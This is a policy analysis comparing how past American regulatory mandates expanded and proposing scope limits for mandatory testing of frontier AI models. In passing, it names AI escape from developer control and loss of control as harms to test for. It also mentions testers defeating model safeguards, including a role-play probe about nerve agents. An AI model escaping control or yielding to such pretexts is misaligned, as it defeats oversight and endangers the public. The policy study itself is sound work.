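All seven American mandates in the table grew beyond their stated purpose, though telephone testing grew only a little. Congress voted for part of the growth, and agencies and presidents added the rest, usually by stretching a law written for something else.

| Regime | Stated purpose | Direction of growth | Who authorised it | What set it off | Limits, and whether they held |
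|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Keep unsafe drugs off the market | Proof that drugs work; tobacco; faster review for companies that serve price and factory policy | Congress for the first two, the FDA alone for the third | Thalidomide; harm from smoking; the administration's economic aims | Six grounds for refusal: held for refusals, not for delays. Exemptions for supplements and doctors' use of devices: held, with one exception |
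| Broadcast licensing | Prevent radio interference | Programme content, network contracts, political balance | The regulator, with the courts' approval until recently | Complaints about programmes; political pressure | Ban on censorship: mostly failed. First Amendment: held for ABC in 2026 |
| Telephone equipment | Protect the network from four harms | Hearing aids, volume controls, fax identification | Congress | Disabled users' needs; unwanted faxes | Closed list of harms and private standards council: held |
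| Radio equipment | Prevent interference | National security, ownership of laboratories, place of manufacture | Congress for named companies, a White House committee and the FCC for all foreign producers | Distrust of Chinese suppliers; hacking | Focus on interference: failed |
| Wiretap mandate | Keep lawful wiretaps working | More data for police, broadband, network security | The FCC | Police requests; the Salt Typhoon breach | Encryption and design clauses: held. Exemption for information services: failed for broadband |
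| Encryption exports | Keep strong ciphers from adversaries | Spare keys for police, including in products sold at home | The President, under emergency powers | Police fear of losing wiretaps | Foreign-availability test: the President suspended it. Two-year end date: held |
| Frontier AI testing | Find cyber, biological and chemical dangers | When companies release models, and to whom | The Commerce Department, on doubtful authority; nobody in OpenAI's case | Mythos; Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Disclaimer of any licensing requirement: did not stop an export directive ten days later |

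The last row is the least certain. Its stated purpose comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) account of CAISI's voluntary tests, but the White House has not published the framework that now governs reviews. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether that framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question few others have raised.

The table omits China, the European Union and Britain. China's rules covered political content from the start, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and Britain's institute cannot require a test.

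### What made the mandates grow

Disasters explain the expansion of drug law well. The sulfanilamide deaths got the 1938 Act through Congress, and thalidomide did the same for the 1962 amendments, though Senator Kefauver had already made his proposal by then. The FCC likewise used the Salt Typhoon breach to justify wider duties for telecoms companies. Disasters mostly don't explain the other cases. No disaster came before the regulation of sermons or the key-recovery bargain, and in June 2026 the fear of a disaster was enough to widen the scope.

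A vague standard best explains the growth of broadcasting regulation, where the phrase "public interest" let the regulator move from preventing interference to requiring political balance without a new law. Vagueness made that growth possible but doesn't explain its timing, because the phrase was in the statute both when the FCC gave up the Fairness Doctrine in 1987 and when it demanded early license renewals from a whole network's stations in 2026. Vagueness also helped FDA reviewers before 1962, when they read effectiveness into the word "safe". It explains much less about radio equipment. The 1968 law was mainly about interference, a fairly precise standard, and the growth came when Congress and the FCC joined it to a second law with a looser test, "unacceptable risk" to national security.

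The explanation that fits the most cases is that officials found it convenient to use a point where companies already had to get permission. Export controls gave the Clinton administration leverage over encryption sold at home, radio certification let officials ban foreign routers without creating a new agency, and merger approvals let the FCC influence newsrooms. Export law later gave the Commerce Department a way to stop an AI model.

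Still, a gate alone does not cause mission creep. For a quarter of a century, telephones had to pass through a federal registration programme that could have enforced many other policies, yet few requirements were added, and Congress ordered those. Convenience also explains little about the proof-of-effectiveness rule, because Congress was changing what the gate was for.

Leverage conditions succeed because applicants are in no position to refuse them, though this does not explain why officials want them. Skydance needed its merger approved, software companies needed to sell abroad, and Anthropic needed its best models back online. All of them made promises. The lawsuits fit this pattern, because almost none came from a company with a request pending before the agency it was suing. Women's health groups sued over Plan B, television writers over the family viewing policy, and a graduate student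 over the encryption rules. ABC had licences until at least 2028, and Hikvision had already lost access to the market.

The wiretap mandate supports this reading. Telephone companies did not need approval before opening a network, so they had less to lose by antagonizing the FCC, and their trade association won in court in 2000. The FCC still expanded the mandate through its interpretation of the law. Removing the approval requirement therefore addresses conditions that an agency can impose because it controls approval, but does little to restrain an agency that interprets its statute broadly.

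### Which limits held

The limits rank roughly as follows, from the strongest record to the weakest. This ranking involves some judgement because no two limits faced the same pressure.

| Limit | Where it held | Where it failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Specific exclusion that a court can enforce | Encryption clause in the wiretap law and the supplements exemption, both since 1994; doctors' use of devices, since 1997 | Information services in the wiretap law |
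| Closed list of harms or grounds | Telephone equipment, since 1975 | Drug approval, where officials delayed instead of refusing |
| Tests in the hands of an outside body | Telephone equipment, since 2001; most wiretap standards | Radio equipment, where the security decision bypasses the laboratories |
| Freedom of speech, enforced in court | ABC in 2026 | Shuler's station; the family viewing policy |
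| Deadlines and expiry dates | The end of the key-recovery bargain; the 30-day encryption review of 2000 | The FDA's sixty-day clock |
| General disclaimers and bans on censorship | No clear case | Section 326; the June 2026 order on AI |

The encryption clause is worth including because police had good reason to want the access it denies them. The list of telephone harms has a cleaner record, but that may be due to luck rather than the strength of the limit, since nobody powerful ever pushed hard against it and wired telephones soon became less important.

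Exclusions held up best when they depended on a fact, such as who supplied the encryption, and when no other clause weakened them. The exemption for information services was also specific, but the FCC used the replacement clause to narrow it.

Closed lists restrict the reasons officials may give for a refusal, but they do not make officials reach a decision, as the Plan B delays showed. They also do not stop an agency from offering separate incentives alongside the licence, as the FDA did with priority vouchers.

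Handing the tests to an outside body worked for telephones because the FCC still decided what they were for. Private laboratories also test radio equipment, but this did not affect the bans on drones and routers because the laboratories have no part in the security decision. Using an outside tester keeps the government from rewriting the test, but this helps little if the government can block the product for another reason.

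General disclaimers have been the least effective limits. Trump's order contained one, and the White House also said in a social media post, quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, that it was not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The Commerce Department restricted two models anyway, under a different law.

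The record favours closed lists, enforceable exclusions and outside testers over disclaimers and bans on censorship, but the comparison is not fair. Section 326 had to restrain a regulator that could take away a company's whole business and had politicians urging it on, whereas the telephone rules restrained engineers whom hardly anyone was lobbying. A closed list might have done no better than Section 326 in broadcasting.

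Congress has also undone several limits that the courts had enforced, including those on false cures, tobacco and shock devices. These limits did not keep the mandate small permanently, but they did stop officials from enlarging it on their own. The expansions had to go through Congress, where opponents got a vote and, in the tobacco case, won new limits in return.

Enforcing one limit backfired when the *Zenith* ruling left nobody able to police radio interference and Congress responded with the public-interest standard. A limit that prevents an agency from doing its original job may not last long, and the standard that replaces it can be much broader.

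### Growth that people now accept

Few Americans would object to requiring companies to show that their drugs work, or to requiring telephones to work with hearing aids. Other expansions of scope did clear damage, such as the encryption rules, which left a lasting weakness in web connections.

Accepted expansions of scope usually differ from harmful ones in that Congress voted for them and the new requirements concerned the product itself. There are exceptions. FDA reviewers began weighing effectiveness before Congress allowed it, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have ignored effectiveness. Even accepted expansions can have serious drawbacks, as the 1962 amendments probably kept a good many new drugs from reaching patients.

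Current approval is also a poor guide because people get used to rules. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that would let interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. When the policy was described as new, 59% approved it, but 75% wanted to extend it when it was described as already in force. Whether it had lasted six months or five years made no significant difference. Respondents were not told whether it had worked.

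Some respondents may have assumed, not unreasonably, that a policy nobody had scrapped was probably useful. The respondents were also ordinary citizens answering a single question about a frightening subject. But the gap is large enough to make popularity a weak test of whether a mandate should have grown. It is better to ask who authorised the growth and whether it addresses the original harm.

### Evidence from wider samples

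Lawyers and historians study these regimes largely because the regimes grew. Dozens of other testing mandates, for lifts or boilers or child car seats, may have kept to their purpose for decades without anyone writing about them. This sample therefore cannot show how often mandates grow, though it can suggest how growth happens and provides some evidence about limits. The evidence for closed lists is thin because it comes mostly from one narrow programme, the testing of telephone equipment.

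The best wider study, *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019), followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010, including many that hardly changed. It coded whether each founding treaty set open-ended goals, such as the EU's "ever closer union", or specified a problem, as the treaty on Rhine shipping does. It also counted how many of 25 policy areas each organisation handled each year.

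The organisations with open-ended treaties took on an average of 6.2 more policy areas after their founding, while those with a specified purpose took on about one. The open-ended group added 0.185 areas a year, roughly eight times the 0.022 added by the other group.

The gap remained in most of the statistical checks. The *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) compares each organisation with itself over time and controls for the number of members and their wealth, democracy and inequality of power. An open-ended treaty was still associated with about one extra policy area every seven to nine years. The treaty's effect was too small to distinguish from chance in one version, which treated the number of areas as a count and controlled for how much the members had in common.

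This is fairly good support for writing purposes narrowly, but Hooghe and colleagues point out that governments that want an organisation to grow write it an open-ended treaty, so the wording may record their plans more than it restrains anyone. The measure is also coarse for this purpose, because an agency that added a test for political slant to a test for weapons might not enter a new policy area. And member states can usually defend themselves against an international secretariat better than an applicant can against a licensing office.

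Nearly 30% of American workers need an occupational licence, and *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped requiring one. They included watchmakers in two states and, in Colorado, egg candlers, who check eggs by holding them up to a light. Alabama dropped its licence for barbers in 1983 and brought it back in 2013. The article attributes the rarity of repeals to lobbying by the licensed professions, which gain from keeping competitors out, and to the cost of reviews.

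Courts did better than legislatures at limiting the reach of licensing. They ended two of the eight licences, and a federal court stopped California from requiring hair braiders to hold a cosmetology licence. Training for that licence can take up to 2,000 hours in some states and seldom covers braiding. The California board was applying its mandate to a neighbouring trade, which looks a lot like an agency expanding its coverage.

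### Sunset clauses and renewal

A sunset clause might help with licences that never go away, because it makes a power lapse unless legislators renew it. Many American states attach one to their agencies. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states and found that 21% ended the board or law under review. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounts for most of these. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%.

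An agency that survives a review can still have its duties expanded or cut, though. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, which they say were not a scientific sample. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal largely unchanged, and two to abolition, while legislators postponed the remaining decision. Texas reviewed 13 bodies in its 2024–25 cycle, and legislators adopted a substantial share of the recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The closest thing to a test for mission creep is in Washington State, where JLARC's *Guide to Sunset Reviews* tells the legislature's auditors to ask whether a programme "complies with legislative intent".

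Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired, even though such laws had grown from about 3% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15% in the nineteenth. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that temporary powers rarely end. But many of these laws probably dealt with passing problems, whereas a power to block products would have officials, and perhaps incumbent companies, arguing for its renewal.

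The Israeli survey experiments suggest that an expiry date may also make a bad power easier to pass. In the first two experiments, people were about as willing to approve the interrogation policy permanently as temporarily. But when 395 people could reject it, approve it temporarily or approve it permanently, 44% chose a temporary version, 39% rejected it and 18% wanted it permanently. People have also been found to prefer extending what already exists, so a sunset clause could help to entrench a power that would have failed as a permanent law. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for renewal.

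Expiry dates also move power towards the legislature, as the legal scholar Gersen argued in 2007. *Get in line* (Baugus, Bose and Jacob, 2021) likewise treats sunset laws as a tool that legislators use against the executive. Expiry dates help when an agency has strayed from its mandate, but they don't stop legislators who want to expand that mandate. Congress has used the five-yearly renewal of drug fees both to narrow the FDA's powers and to widen them.

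Most other research on sunset laws measures financial outcomes. One study that Baugus and Bose cite found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much bolder claim, based on about 60 years of state data. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary that Quandt wrote, reports an average gain in income per person of 27% within ten years. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, gives a range of 27% to 60%.

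It is hard to believe that reviewing state agencies produces gains that large, and Quandt concedes in the summary that a subset of states drives the largest estimates and that the gains taper off after about five years. The Tennessee result is more interesting. Administrative rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and income rose by an estimated $3,000 per person compared with a statistical stand-in for the state. That gain lasted. Legislators who must renew each new rule have a regular chance to notice that an agency has started asking a new question. But this is evidence from one state, and Jones and Quandt measured income, not how agencies used their powers.

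## Designing scope limits for frontier model testing

Legislators could copy most of the limits that kept older mandates narrow, but AI makes several of them harder to write. The four ways a telephone could harm the network stayed the same for decades, while the abilities that worry AI testers can change within a year. A frontier model is also a general system, so the skill it uses to repair a program can help someone break into it. And testers have to keep many of their questions secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice when the questions change.

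### A list of harms, with temporary additions

A closed list for AI testing works better if it names harms instead of abilities. Almost any useful model can find flaws in software, so a list that included this ability would let officials examine nearly everything a model does. If the list instead names attacks on hospitals or power grids, a judge can check whether a test falls within it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas where Anthropic's chief executive wants mandatory tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other risks. Automated research is the hardest of the four to confine because it is an ability that hurts nobody by itself.

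Even a closed list can expand if its terms are vague. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Whoever writes the test for loss of control will therefore decide much of what the law covers. An AI law could let anyone appeal against a test that goes beyond the list, as the telephone rules do.

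The bigger problem is that a danger testers first see in one company's closed model could be freely available before a legislature finishes its hearings. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

A middle course is to let the agency add a harm for a limited time. The agency would publish a finding that names the new harm and gives evidence that it could kill or injure people on the same scale as the harms already listed. Testing could then start at once. The addition would expire after twelve months unless the legislature wrote it into law, and the agency could not add the harm again on the same evidence. Legislators would have the year's test results when they voted.

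The EU's compute threshold has the opposite default, since the Commission's changes stand unless Parliament or the Council objects. Congress could not copy this approach by giving one chamber a veto, because the Supreme Court held one-chamber vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Requiring a new statute avoids that problem.

Twelve months is a guess, but a shorter period would give Congress too little time, and a much longer one would let a president rely on an addition for most of a term. The arrangement has weaknesses at any length. A deadlocked legislature would let good tests lapse along with bad ones, and the Israeli survey experiments suggest that people accept a doubtful power more readily when it is temporary.

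### A compute trigger that ages

A law also has to define which models it covers. Most laws and bills set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, because a company can measure that number before anyone tests the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

The compute threshold is becoming a worse compromise. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The July FRONTIER bill sets its threshold at that figure, so it would have excluded most of a leading developer's models that year. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's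 Shortform* on LessWrong, noted that Mythos and Fable could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". The threshold might therefore have covered the models behind the June dispute and missed many of the others.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 FLOPs as a training-compute threshold that should rise over time, so that it would keep covering only a few systems. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted to lower it to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because regulators relied on this threshold alone. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

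Raising the threshold allows for cheaper chips, and lowering it allows for better algorithms. The effect of better algorithms is easy to put into figures. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a model that needs C operations today will need only

C / g^t

operations after t years. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. At 3, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for about two years of progress. At 60, it makes up for less than seven months. With that much uncertainty, no legislature can choose a number that will still be right when it next looks at the law.

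Developers can also build more capable models without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. It finds that every existing regime counts training computation and none imposes a duty based on the computation used for answers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

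The agency therefore needs some power to move the threshold, and the law has to stop it from using that power to reach companies it dislikes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators revise thresholds quickly and use test results to calibrate them. A legislature could turn that into a formula by requiring the agency to set the threshold each year at the size of the smallest training run known to have produced a model that failed a test for a listed harm. Officials would have little discretion, and a company could check the figure against the published results.

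Under that formula the threshold could only fall, so the law would gradually reach more developers and would need a second condition to keep most of them out. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes one version, which covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own dominance, and this condition partly answers it. But it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It might be better to cover everyone above the compute threshold and exempt developers that pass a short screening test, much as the EU lets developers rebut its presumption.

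Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers use it to agree on limits to their own progress. Loss should track a model's abilities more closely than a count of operations does. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so on its own it would miss some of the abilities testers care about.

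### A tester that cannot block

Testers who have no power over a model's release cannot demand concessions in exchange for approving it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a well-known example of this arrangement in American government. It investigates plane crashes and train derailments, but it cannot regulate an airline, only recommend changes. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress made it a separate body in 1974 because an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, since the department's own rules might be among the causes of a crash.

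The Commerce Department has a similar conflict over AI, since it promotes American technology abroad, runs the testing centre and controls exports. A law could assign testing to one body and the decision to block a model to another. The tester would report whether a model poses a listed harm, and the blocking agency could read the report but not choose what the tests cover.

The Supreme Court made it harder to protect such a tester in June 2026, when it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the President's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the Court recognised that some offices carry no executive power, and it left open whether bodies in the legislative branch could keep their protection. The President will therefore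 almost certainly be free to dismiss the head of an agency that can block a release. The head of a body that only tests and reports might still be protected, particularly if Congress put the body in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office.

A congressional tester would find it harder to get classified information about weapons, and developers might cooperate less if they expected their results to turn up in hearings. Private verifiers would avoid the dismissal problem, but the developers pay them.

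OpenAI's blueprint also separates testing from blocking, but it gives nobody the power to block. The government would have to test each of the most capable models before release, and the developer could then release the model whatever the result, provided it published the findings and its response. Khan compares this to a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". This design is the safest against mission creep because officials have no blocking power to misuse, but it is weakest against catastrophe, since neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit undoes an attack.

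### What officials may do with the results

Accident investigators get unusually full cooperation. Airlines and manufacturers can join an inquiry as parties and supply technical help, and the NTSB form they sign forbids them to withhold anything relevant. One reason they can be this open is that the inquiry does not assign blame. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*, describes a fact-finding proceeding with "no adverse parties".

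Congress backed this up in 1958 with a use limitation. Under the U.S. Code, "no part" of an NTSB accident report may serve as evidence in a suit for damages over a matter that the report mentions. Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, the bar covers the report that gives the Board's view of the probable cause, but not the investigators' factual reports. A crash victim's family can therefore use the measurements of the wreckage but must prove the cause with its own experts. Courts enforce the bar. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out both a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

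An AI law should copy the bar but draw the line elsewhere, requiring the tester to publish its conclusions and keep its transcripts confidential. In a crash inquiry, the facts are harmless and the judgement is sensitive. In a weapons test it is nearly the reverse, because a transcript of how testers defeated a model's safeguards shows others how to do it again, while the tester's conclusion is what the public most needs to know.

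The NTSB rule is also too narrow to copy word for word, since it restricts only suits for damages. Prosecutors, tax inspectors and trade negotiators are free to read the reports. A law on AI testing would do better to list the permitted uses and forbid all others. Someone harmed by a model could still demand the developer's own records in court, as a crash victim's family can.

A limit on how test results may be used is hard to enforce when the tester is an intelligence agency such as the NSA, because no outsider would see the agency use the results in its own hacking. Congress could require an inspector general to check the access logs, but the only reliable protection is to keep the test transcripts away from the part of the agency that breaks into foreign computers.

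### Deadlines and the burden of proof

Film censorship offers the best model for a deadline. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's censorship system by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. The state admitted that the board would have approved it, but a court still convicted Freedman.

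Maryland's film censorship law set no deadline for the board's decisions. If the board refused a film, the cinema had to sue and could not show the film in the meantime. In the one case with a recorded timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, so the censors' decisions lasted mainly because few cinemas would sue over one film.

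The Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction and set out the safeguards that a censorship system needs:

- the censor must prove that the law allows it to ban the film
- within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it
- any ban before the court's ruling may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that a sound decision allows
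- the court must reach a final decision promptly

Three years later the Supreme Court (1968) struck down Chicago's film ordinance, which allowed 50 to 57 days for official review and did not provide for a prompt ruling by a judge.

Applied to AI, these safeguards would give the agency perhaps 30 days to test a model. To stop a release, the agency would have to file a case and prove that the model poses a listed harm. Filing would freeze the release for perhaps two weeks while a judge considered whether to extend the freeze. If the agency did not file, the developer could release the model. Under ordinary deemed clearance, an official can object on the last day and the company then has to sue, which companies with a request pending have hardly ever done. Requiring the agency to go to court therefore removes one of the main reasons improper demands succeed.

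The Constitution probably does not require these safeguards for a weapons test. *Freedman* protects expression, and in *Junger* an appeals court held that the government may regulate what software does. Congress could still adopt the safeguards because they work. A test that judged a model's opinions would be closer to film censorship, and courts might well require the safeguards or forbid the test altogether, as Justice Douglas would have forbidden film censorship.

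The Court also suggested fitting the time limits to the industry. Cinemas book films well in advance, so a distributor can submit one early enough to settle any dispute before opening night. AI developers usually know their release date too, but they update their models often, and a full review of each small change would be excessive. The law would need a rule on how much a model must change before it needs another test.

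Secrecy complicates the court's role. The agency should give the developer written reasons that state the harm, the test result and the change that would fix it, but the judge may also need to see the test questions. A judge could treat test transcripts the way the law treats unpublished cockpit recordings. A court may order an airline to hand over such a recording if a party cannot otherwise get a fair trial, but it must keep the recording under seal and limit its use to that case. Under a similar rule, the government would have had to show at least Anthropic and the court what it feared in June.

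### Conditions and opinions

A ban on using reviews to extract unrelated commitments has to cover offers from developers as well as demands from officials, because companies tend to describe their concessions as voluntary. It also has to cover the speed of a review, or officials could reward concessions with faster reviews, as the FDA can with its priority vouchers. The simplest rule is that nobody may ask for or accept a commitment from a developer under review unless it reduces a danger that the tests found. The agency should also publish every commitment it accepts.

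Developers may keep quiet about a breach, so the law should let other people sue, especially customers who lose access. One of Anthropic's customers went to court over the June directive.

The ban on testing lawful opinion needs similar care, because Section 326 left the FCC free to weigh past programmes. An AI law should forbid officials from considering a model's lawful opinions at any stage, including when they choose which models to test and how quickly. The ban should also cover refusals, since an official might otherwise object to a model declining to praise a policy.

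### Expiry and renewal

A temporary addition to the law's list should expire quickly, and the mandate itself could last about five years. Before each renewal, auditors outside the agency would compare the tests it had run with that list. They would need access to the secret questions, because otherwise the agency could relabel a political test as a security test.

The limits should stay in force after the power to test expires. If the whole law lapsed, the ban on leverage conditions would lapse too, while the Commerce Department kept its export powers. Officials would then be freer than before the law existed, because companies would be used to handing over their models.

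### A scope clause and four requests

A short clause that combines these limits might read as follows:

1. The Tester may test a covered model only to find out whether it could (a) help someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, (b) carry out or substantially assist a cyberattack that endangers life, or (c) escape its developer's control.
2. The Agency may add a harm for up to twelve months by publishing evidence that it could cause mass casualties. The addition then ends unless Congress has enacted it, and the Agency may not repeat it on the same evidence.
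3. No official may test for, or take into account, the lawful opinions that a model expresses or declines to express.
4. While a model is under review, no official may seek or accept a commitment from its developer, or change the speed of the review, except to reduce a harm that the tests found.
5. Officials may use test materials only to make and defend decisions under this Act. They may also warn the police or likely victims of a specific attack that someone is preparing.
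6. The developer may release the model 30 days after submitting it unless the Agency has asked a court to stop the release. The Agency must prove that the model poses a harm listed in paragraph 1 or added under paragraph 2.
7. No official may use another law to delay or restrict a model's release because of what the model can do.

Suppose the Agency first wants to test whether a model can carry out AI research without people. Paragraph 1 does not mention this ability. Its link to loss of control is too indirect to rely on, because a model can be an excellent researcher and still obey its developer. The Agency would have to use paragraph 2 and publish evidence that automated research could lead to mass casualties, for example by producing a far more dangerous successor that nobody had time to check. Some evidence exists. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was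 accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, though it has also reported that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

If the finding held up, the Tester could set the model research tasks for a year, but it could not ask for everything relevant to the subject. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last two describe the company rather than the model, so they fall outside a clause about testing models. Congress might well want those figures, but it should require them in a separate reporting law.

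Paragraph 3 rules out tests for political slant, and the Agency cannot use a temporary addition to allow them. Tests that involve politics without judging it are harder to classify. For example, the Tester may want to know whether a model that refuses to explain nerve agents will do so for a user who claims to be a freedom fighter. The clause allows this test because it concerns weapons. It does not allow a test of how well the model persuades voters, although foreign governments may one day use models for this. This reduces security somewhat, but it keeps officials out of questions about speech.

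The demand for lower prices fails under paragraph 4 even if the developer offers the discount unprompted. A request to give hospitals early access, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model, is borderline. If the tests found that the model could break into hospital networks, early access would reduce that harm, and the Agency may accept it. The Agency could not require the access to be free, because free access would reduce the harm no more than paid access, at least for hospitals that can pay.

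Finally, the police ask for test transcripts. Paragraph 5 blocks a general request. Most transcripts record the testers' own attacks, from which the police would learn little about crime and a good deal about how to misuse the model. Developers may also submit logs of real users who tried to build weapons, and the police have a much better argument for seeing those. If the logs show that someone is preparing an attack, the Agency can warn the police. For past crimes, the police can take a warrant to the developer, which holds the original logs. The clause therefore prevents the police from using the testing system to avoid getting a warrant, but still lets them obtain the evidence with one.

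### Three objections

Many people would want the tests to cover much more. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) thinks a review should answer one question, "Is this model safe to release?" The public may well assume that a model that passed a government test is safe in general, even though the Tester looked only for weapons, hacking and escape. Khan lists what a narrow definition of safety leaves out, including fraud, discrimination, privacy and lost jobs, and notes that these are the harms behind most existing AI regulation. Unlike most of the catastrophes, they are already happening. Khan finds the narrow focus defensible but also convenient for the companies, because it moves the burden from them to the government.

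These harms deserve laws, but most do not need mandatory testing before release. A regulator can order a company to fix a discriminatory product after release and compensate people, but no such order can undo an epidemic. Even the 20 groups that want binding standards for advanced AI treat safety rules for children's chatbots as a separate measure in their September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). The political weakness of this reply is that Congress may pass the narrow law but never the others, leaving some harms with no test at all.

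A tester with narrow authority to block releases could still study a wider range of risks. For example, it could study bias or fraud in models already on sale and publish its findings, as long as nobody could hold up a release over them. It could also report any unlisted danger it notices during a weapons test, and Congress and the Agency could then decide whether to add it to the list.

The objection to deadlines is that they favour release when the testers are busy or short of staff. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer go ahead without penalty if the government has not finished in time. Staff shortages are likely. Sexton puts the testing centre's budget at $15 million a year, somewhat above the $10 million in other accounts, and wants at least $100 million. A government that disliked testing could also underfund the testers so that deadlines pass before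 they finish.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. One extension of 15 days, with written reasons, seems reasonable. More than one would bring back the restarts of the early FDA clock. Fees from developers would help more, as they did at the FDA, particularly if the Tester had to refund them when it missed a deadline. Open-weight models need a stricter rule because nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off if testers find a problem a week late. For open-weight models, the law could allow a longer review and a longer freeze while the court decides.

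The last and most serious objection is that even a careful testing law doesn't by itself stop a president from controlling AI companies through export controls, procurement, emergency powers or informal pressure. Sexton considers the government's veto over releases "already the status quo". Paragraph 7 is meant to close the other routes. It refers to a restriction's connection with what the model can do, rather than to officials' motives, because officials can too easily claim a different motive, as they might under the July FRONTIER bill. Even so, it would need exceptions for sanctions and ordinary sales to foreign armies, and officials would try to fit their demands within those exceptions. They could also punish a developer in unrelated ways, such as cancelling its contracts.

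A law can't prevent officials from privately asking a company to delay a release, but it could require the company to publish any such request within a few days or face a penalty. Outsiders could discuss the request over GPT-5.6 mainly because OpenAI disclosed it. A developer that fears the next export directive might still prefer paying the penalty to disclosing the request.
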